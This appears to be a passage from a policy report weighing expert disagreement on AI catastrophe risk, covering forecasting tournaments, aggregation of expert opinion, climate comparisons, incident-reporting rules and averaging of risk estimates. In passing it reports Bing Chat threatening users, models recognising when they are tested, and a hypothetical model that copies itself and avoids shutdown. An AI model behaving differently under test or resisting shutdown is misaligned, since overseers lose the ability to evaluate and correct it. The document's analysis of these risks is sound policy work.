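By 2 December the institute had corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the design by saying that they can score a forecast of a vote, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also said that the error did not affect their five main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. Titotal suggested asking people directly what they believe and then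 adding a question that researchers can score.

The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because experts give a probability. But it is the probability that most panel members will *agree* that AGI exists, so an expert who thought her colleagues would be slow to admit it might give a date several years later than when she believed AGI would arrive.

### From abilities to harm

Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's abilities, which is a reason to give rapid progress more weight than the panels did. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress to 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If the moderate scenario is left out for simplicity, raising the chance of rapid progress from 20 to 50 per cent would raise the overall risk from 3.6 to 6 per cent. That is a substantial increase, but it would not resolve the disagreement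 between sceptics and pessimists. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides already expected very powerful AI by 2100, and their estimates of existential catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold.

Accuracy at short-term forecasting does not show whose long-term predictions about AI to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

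A few forecasts with known outcomes relate more directly to harm. Participants in the AI Digest survey gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had already crossed a threshold in biology that most experts in one of its studies had not expected it to reach until 2030. Both cases suggest that experts can underestimate dangerous abilities as well as useful ones, but they do not show how often people will use those abilities to kill, or how well governments and laboratories will prevent it.

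No one has a track record of forecasting unprecedented catastrophes, and the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent since the start of 2023, the chance of getting through four years safely would have been about 96 per cent. If it had been 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been 99.6 per cent. Someone who predicted every year that no catastrophe would happen would have been right each time, and would very probably have been right at either level of risk.

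## Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

Track records cannot settle the dispute over AI catastrophe, so governments might prefer to wait for the experts to agree. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much agreement would prove and what governments can usefully do without it.

### What agreement proves

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how people who cannot judge a technical question can reasonably choose between experts who contradict each other. He lists five things to consider: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, their qualifications, their interests and their track records. Experts have almost no track record on AI catastrophe, and few outsiders can follow all the arguments, so public debate relies heavily on numbers, such as how many researchers signed a statement.

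Goldman shows that the number of people who share a view can be worthless as evidence. Suppose an expert would warn of a danger 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who started with even odds should raise the probability of danger to 80 per cent on hearing the warning. A second warning, from an equally good expert who had investigated separately, would raise it to 94 per cent. But if the second person is a disciple who believes whatever the first one believes, the probability stays at 80 per cent, and a hundred more disciples would not change it. A disciple who repeats the expert's opinion only 40 per cent of the time also adds no information if he is as likely to repeat it when it is wrong as when it is right.

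*When experts disagree* (2006) disputes this principle, arguing that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection is somewhat persuasive outside Goldman's extreme cases, because choosing whom to follow can itself take judgement. Still, Goldman does not require experts to work in isolation. A second expert can add evidence by running her own experiment, or by checking the first expert's reasons for flaws and finding none.

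The best-known argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, when each member of a group is more likely than not to choose the right one and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

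Experts rarely make independent errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), even a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because people who never speak may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads one time in five, even a million jurors will be right only about 80 per cent of the time.

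The 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 survey have read many of the same papers and worked with similar models. A sample that large has little random error, but its size does not correct a mistake that most of them share. The Delphi panel's members also saw one another's answers. Readers cannot tell from the final ratings that Saeri and colleagues report whether the members then copied one another or did the critical checking that Goldman values.

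Agreement between fields with different methods is better evidence than agreement within one field, because the same mistake is less likely to affect all of them. If laboratory tests misrepresented how AI systems behave, the safety researchers who rely on those tests might all be wrong, but ethics researchers who study AI in courts and hiring offices would have no reason to make the same mistake. However, these fields seldom answer the same question. Economists, for example, have no findings on whether a model will hide its goals.

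Weak oversight is one of the few subjects on which several fields agree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that it concerns both ethics and safety researchers, and hardly any of the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations survey expected national institutions to be keeping pace with AI in 2035. These groups read the same news and some of their members work together, so their agreement is not fully independent.

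A statement that has held up under review by people who disagree with each other deserves more trust than one signed by a hundred people who already agreed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, but also Arvind Narayanan, who sees AI as a normal technology, and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the 2023 survey. However, the advisers did not have to endorse the report, so their names do not show that they agree with all of it.

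### The comparison with climate science

Climate change is the usual example of a scientific consensus that governments can act on. Studies of that consensus mostly count published findings on whether human activity is warming the planet. That activity is already under way, and its effects are measurable. Researchers can check thermometer readings against satellite or ocean measurements, and physics explains why carbon dioxide should warm the air.

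Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect forecasts. A respondent who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance is offering a judgement, not a finding that others could replicate. Even if nearly all AI researchers gave the same figure, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the agreement among climate papers, because the researchers could all have formed their opinion from the same few arguments.

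The contrast with climate research is smaller for harm that AI already does. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity robust, and researchers could count findings on such subjects much as climate researchers do. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence for risks that depend on future abilities comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

Climate scientists once faced similar disagreement. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who describe how scientists predicted damage from global warming and damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected either, which gave people a reason to look. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer still argued that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. A consensus on AI risk like the one that now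 exists on climate may therefore come too late to prevent the harm. But early climate scientists could work from well-understood physics, and no comparably strong theory predicts what very capable AI systems will do.

### The case for restraint

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom, and that an estimate with no method behind it does not provide one.

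Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the past crashes of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction from AI closely enough to help. Astronomers can estimate how often giant asteroids strike by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded. No similar model links today's AI systems to a future loss of control. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, after AI experts had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

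A good record on other questions would not solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but this would worsen her score so little that detecting the error would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

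This thought experiment is a stronger argument against small estimates than against large ones. By Narayanan and Kapoor's rough formula, a forecaster who never went below 20 per cent could be detected under the first rule after about 600 forecasts. Even so, a forecaster with a good record on other subjects might not be as good at forecasting AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use estimates of AI risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Yet anyone who multiplies even a 1 per cent risk by billions of lives can justify almost any policy, including stopping AI development.

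Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader accepted their test that a policy should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted to add a second test, that it should also do some good if the risk is high.

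Another reader asked what forecasters assume about efforts to prevent the disaster when they estimate its probability. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect it. But it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much that policy would reduce the risk, and most published estimates do not include this information.

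Mistaken rules can also do harm. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would certainly hurt the people who use them, while the danger it would protect against is uncertain. Delaying AI would also do harm if it meant that cures for diseases came later.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an argument that faster development can reduce existential risk by bringing forward the technology that makes AI safe. This argument holds only if safety advances quickly enough to catch up with the danger. The article also summarises a 2024 model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which explosive growth is worth a risk of extinction only if people either keep valuing each doubling of their income almost as much as the last, however rich they become, or expect AI to lengthen their lives greatly.

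For reasons like these, many people want strong evidence before governments make commitments that are hard to reverse. Rishi Bommasani and 16 others write, in an article quoted by Casper and colleagues, that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the state's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants to keep to existing regulation until researchers understand how much danger AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

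Experts who agree about a danger may still want different remedies. If two experts fear AI-assisted cyberattacks, one may want to restrict the models that can carry them out, while the other may want defenders to get those models first. Noah Smith declined to sign the economists' statement of July 2026 because it called for action without naming a policy.

### The case for acting first

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, but it gives reasons to doubt that waiting will bring clear evidence. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability, and developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know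 to themselves.

Their own findings were soon out of date. Using research published before December 2025, they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026 METR had measured a model that completed three-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time.

Some AI companies have already acted without waiting for proof of harm. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

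Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Ignorance about AI's risks may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it strengthens the case for process rules.

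They think governments won't get the evidence just by waiting, because companies control much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could use in court.

Evidence is also easiest to find for harms that are simple to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and that record was part of why engineers neglected warnings.

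Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents. In February 2025 they compared Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None fully required independent assessments, and only the European Union fully required incident reports. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn voluntary practices into law.

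The argument is weaker where Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They print extracts from a 2024 letter opposing the California bill, 1965 congressional testimony on tobacco and Singer's 1990 paper, and invite readers to guess which is which. The wording is strikingly similar, but people can ask for evidence honestly, and some feared dangers turn out not to exist.

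They also object that five of the 17 people who wrote the Bommasani article had ties to industry that it did not disclose. Goldman cites a study that gives a reason to take such ties seriously. Among reports on new cancer drugs, 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check an argument, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

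Process rules are limited too, because the information they produce improves safety only if somebody acts on it. An incident report would be useless after an accident that nobody can correct.

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power set a safety standard and make the manufacturer or operator show that a design meets it, without waiting for experts to agree on how dangerous the design is. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

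By comparison, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about one in 20,000 a year, which is half the nuclear benchmark but for a far worse outcome. AI companies cannot support such figures with component tests and decades of operating records, as aircraft and reactor makers can, so a numerical limit for AI would be open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. It is easier to borrow those industries' burden of proof, which would require a company to give good reasons to think its system is safe, even if critics have not proved it dangerous.

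Governments also need to know how much safety is worth. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk falls within the next two decades, the country could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year to prevent it, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of his fuller model, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, about $300 billion for the United States, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

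Jones points out that sums this large have a precedent, since the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. But his result depends on the size of the risk and how much of it spending can remove, and nobody knows either. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the simple calculation would justify 0.5 per cent of GDP a year instead of 5. If spending could not reduce the risk at all, the right amount would be zero.

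*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers whether society should develop transformative AI at all. In its main scenario, AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year but may cause extinction as soon as it takes over. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare should go ahead only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If nobody can stop development, removing the risk would be worth at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun estimates. That figure is far above Jones's 1 per cent, partly because the calculation assumes that the money would remove the risk completely.

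### Two averages of the same opinions

To use such calculations, a government needs a single probability, but experts offer many. The philosopher Brian Weatherson poses the problem with two imaginary experts, Ivy and Zack. Someone who trusts them both would adopt either expert's probability after hearing it alone, but it is not obvious what that person should believe after hearing both.

Suppose half the experts on a panel put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent and the other half put it at 20 per cent, much like the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The median is not useful here, because adding one expert to either side would move it to that side's estimate. The mean is about 10 per cent.

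Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 0.1 per cent means odds of 1 to 999, or about 0.001, and 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The square root of 0.001 × 0.25 is about 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

Now suppose a policy would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever the risk is. At $10 million a life, this is what it would be worth to a country of 340 million people:

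| Estimate | Risk | Reduction, in percentage points | Value per person | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.01 | $1,000 | $0.34 trillion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 0.16 | $16,000 | $5.4 trillion |
| Ordinary mean | 10% | 1 | $100,000 | $34 trillion |
| Pessimists | 20% | 2 | $200,000 | $68 trillion |

If the policy cost 2 per cent of American GDP a year for 20 years, the total would be about $12 trillion at today's level of output. The policy would be worth nearly three times its cost by the ordinary mean of the experts' estimates, but less than half its cost by the geometric mean of the same estimates. Whether it was worth adopting would therefore depend on the method of averaging. A policy that cost $100 billion in total would be worth having even by the sceptics' figure, provided they agreed that it would remove a tenth of the risk.

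The right average depends on why the experts disagree. If half of them have understood the problem and half have not, and nobody can tell which half is which, the risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the overall risk is the ordinary mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if all the experts are making rough estimates of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The adversarial collaboration found two groups with different views of how the world works, which fits the first case better.

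Both methods have weaknesses. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent, the ordinary mean would stay at about 10 per cent, even though they had become much more confident. The geometric mean would fall from 1.6 to 0.16 per cent, and a single expert who answered zero would reduce it to zero.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to show the whole range of possibilities, and finds it more likely than not that the true risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is below 3 per cent. His best single estimate is 1.6 per cent. The full range better describes what people know, but a government deciding how much to spend still has to consider the unlikely cases in which the risk is high, just as homeowners sensibly buy fire insurance even though most houses never burn down.

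Averaging can also produce a policy that half the experts reject. Both averages are well above the 0.28 per cent limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*, so a planner who used either would not develop the technology. The sceptics would develop it, because their own figure is below the limit.

### Policies and the beliefs they require

Governments can avoid some of these difficulties by asking what a person would have to believe to support each policy.

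| Policy | What supporters have to believe |
|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | AI systems sometimes fail seriously, and companies do not always disclose it |
| Testing by outsiders | Companies should not be the only judges of their own products |
| Better measurement of AI's abilities and effects | Governments know too little to choose well |
| A halt to frontier development | The danger is high and near, a halt would reduce it, and the benefits can wait |
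| No new rules | Existing law is enough, or any new rule would do more harm than good |

Incident reporting appeals to people who agree on little else. Hinton, Bengio and the 400 scientists who called for an international regulator want companies to disclose AI breaches. The Bommasani article also supports incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that are useful even if the risk of extinction is negligible, as reports of AI failures in hospitals or banks would be. Casado's position is less clear, because he opposes new rules until researchers know how much danger AI adds, and incident reports are one of the better ways to find out.

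Narayanan and Kapoor also favour audits. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already committed to risk assessments, so a legal requirement should not burden them much. People are likely to disagree more about what should happen when a model fails. Many who support a process rule, such as requiring the company to publish the result, would want much stronger evidence before accepting a substantive rule, such as letting a regulator block the model's release.

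Better measurement has perhaps the fewest opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting AI's capabilities and economic effects, and studying how people's work changes when they use it. The organisers of the economists' statement also want more research, but not as a substitute for action. "Waiting for certainty means arriving too late", Anton Korinek said in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement.

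These shared measures may not be enough. Swoboda and colleagues set out an argument that they would be, on the grounds that AI can threaten humanity's existence only because of human failings, which society already has other reasons to correct. The argument concludes that there is little need for special work on superintelligence or an AI takeover. They consider this last step open to debate, and it is the weakest. Better computer security would help against both criminals and escaped AI models, but it would not show anyone how to give a superhuman system the right goals. In the adversarial collaboration, a law requiring tests before release would not have changed the risk estimate of either the median sceptic or the median concerned participant, so some measures may attract wide support partly because they change so little.

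Supporting a halt to frontier development takes much more than a high estimate of the risk. Evan Hubinger fears extinction within a decade, yet he works at Anthropic. Some employees of leading companies want training to stop, but agreeing with them requires believing that rivals, including those in other countries, would stop too or would be less dangerous on their own. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on development outright.

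Refusing to make any new rules is almost as hard to justify. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the best-known sceptics about extinction risk, say that governments should do something. Some people may oppose compulsory incident reports because they fear heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but only if the reports persuaded policymakers that heavier regulation was necessary.

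Governments could also agree in advance on what would justify stronger measures. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions "if-then" safety commitments, which take effect only when a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. A law might, for example, require a company to stop training any model that can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Sceptics who think such abilities are far away should expect the rule to restrict companies very little, while people who think they are close would get a halt when they most want one. The rule would depend on tests that reliably detect those abilities, but models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.
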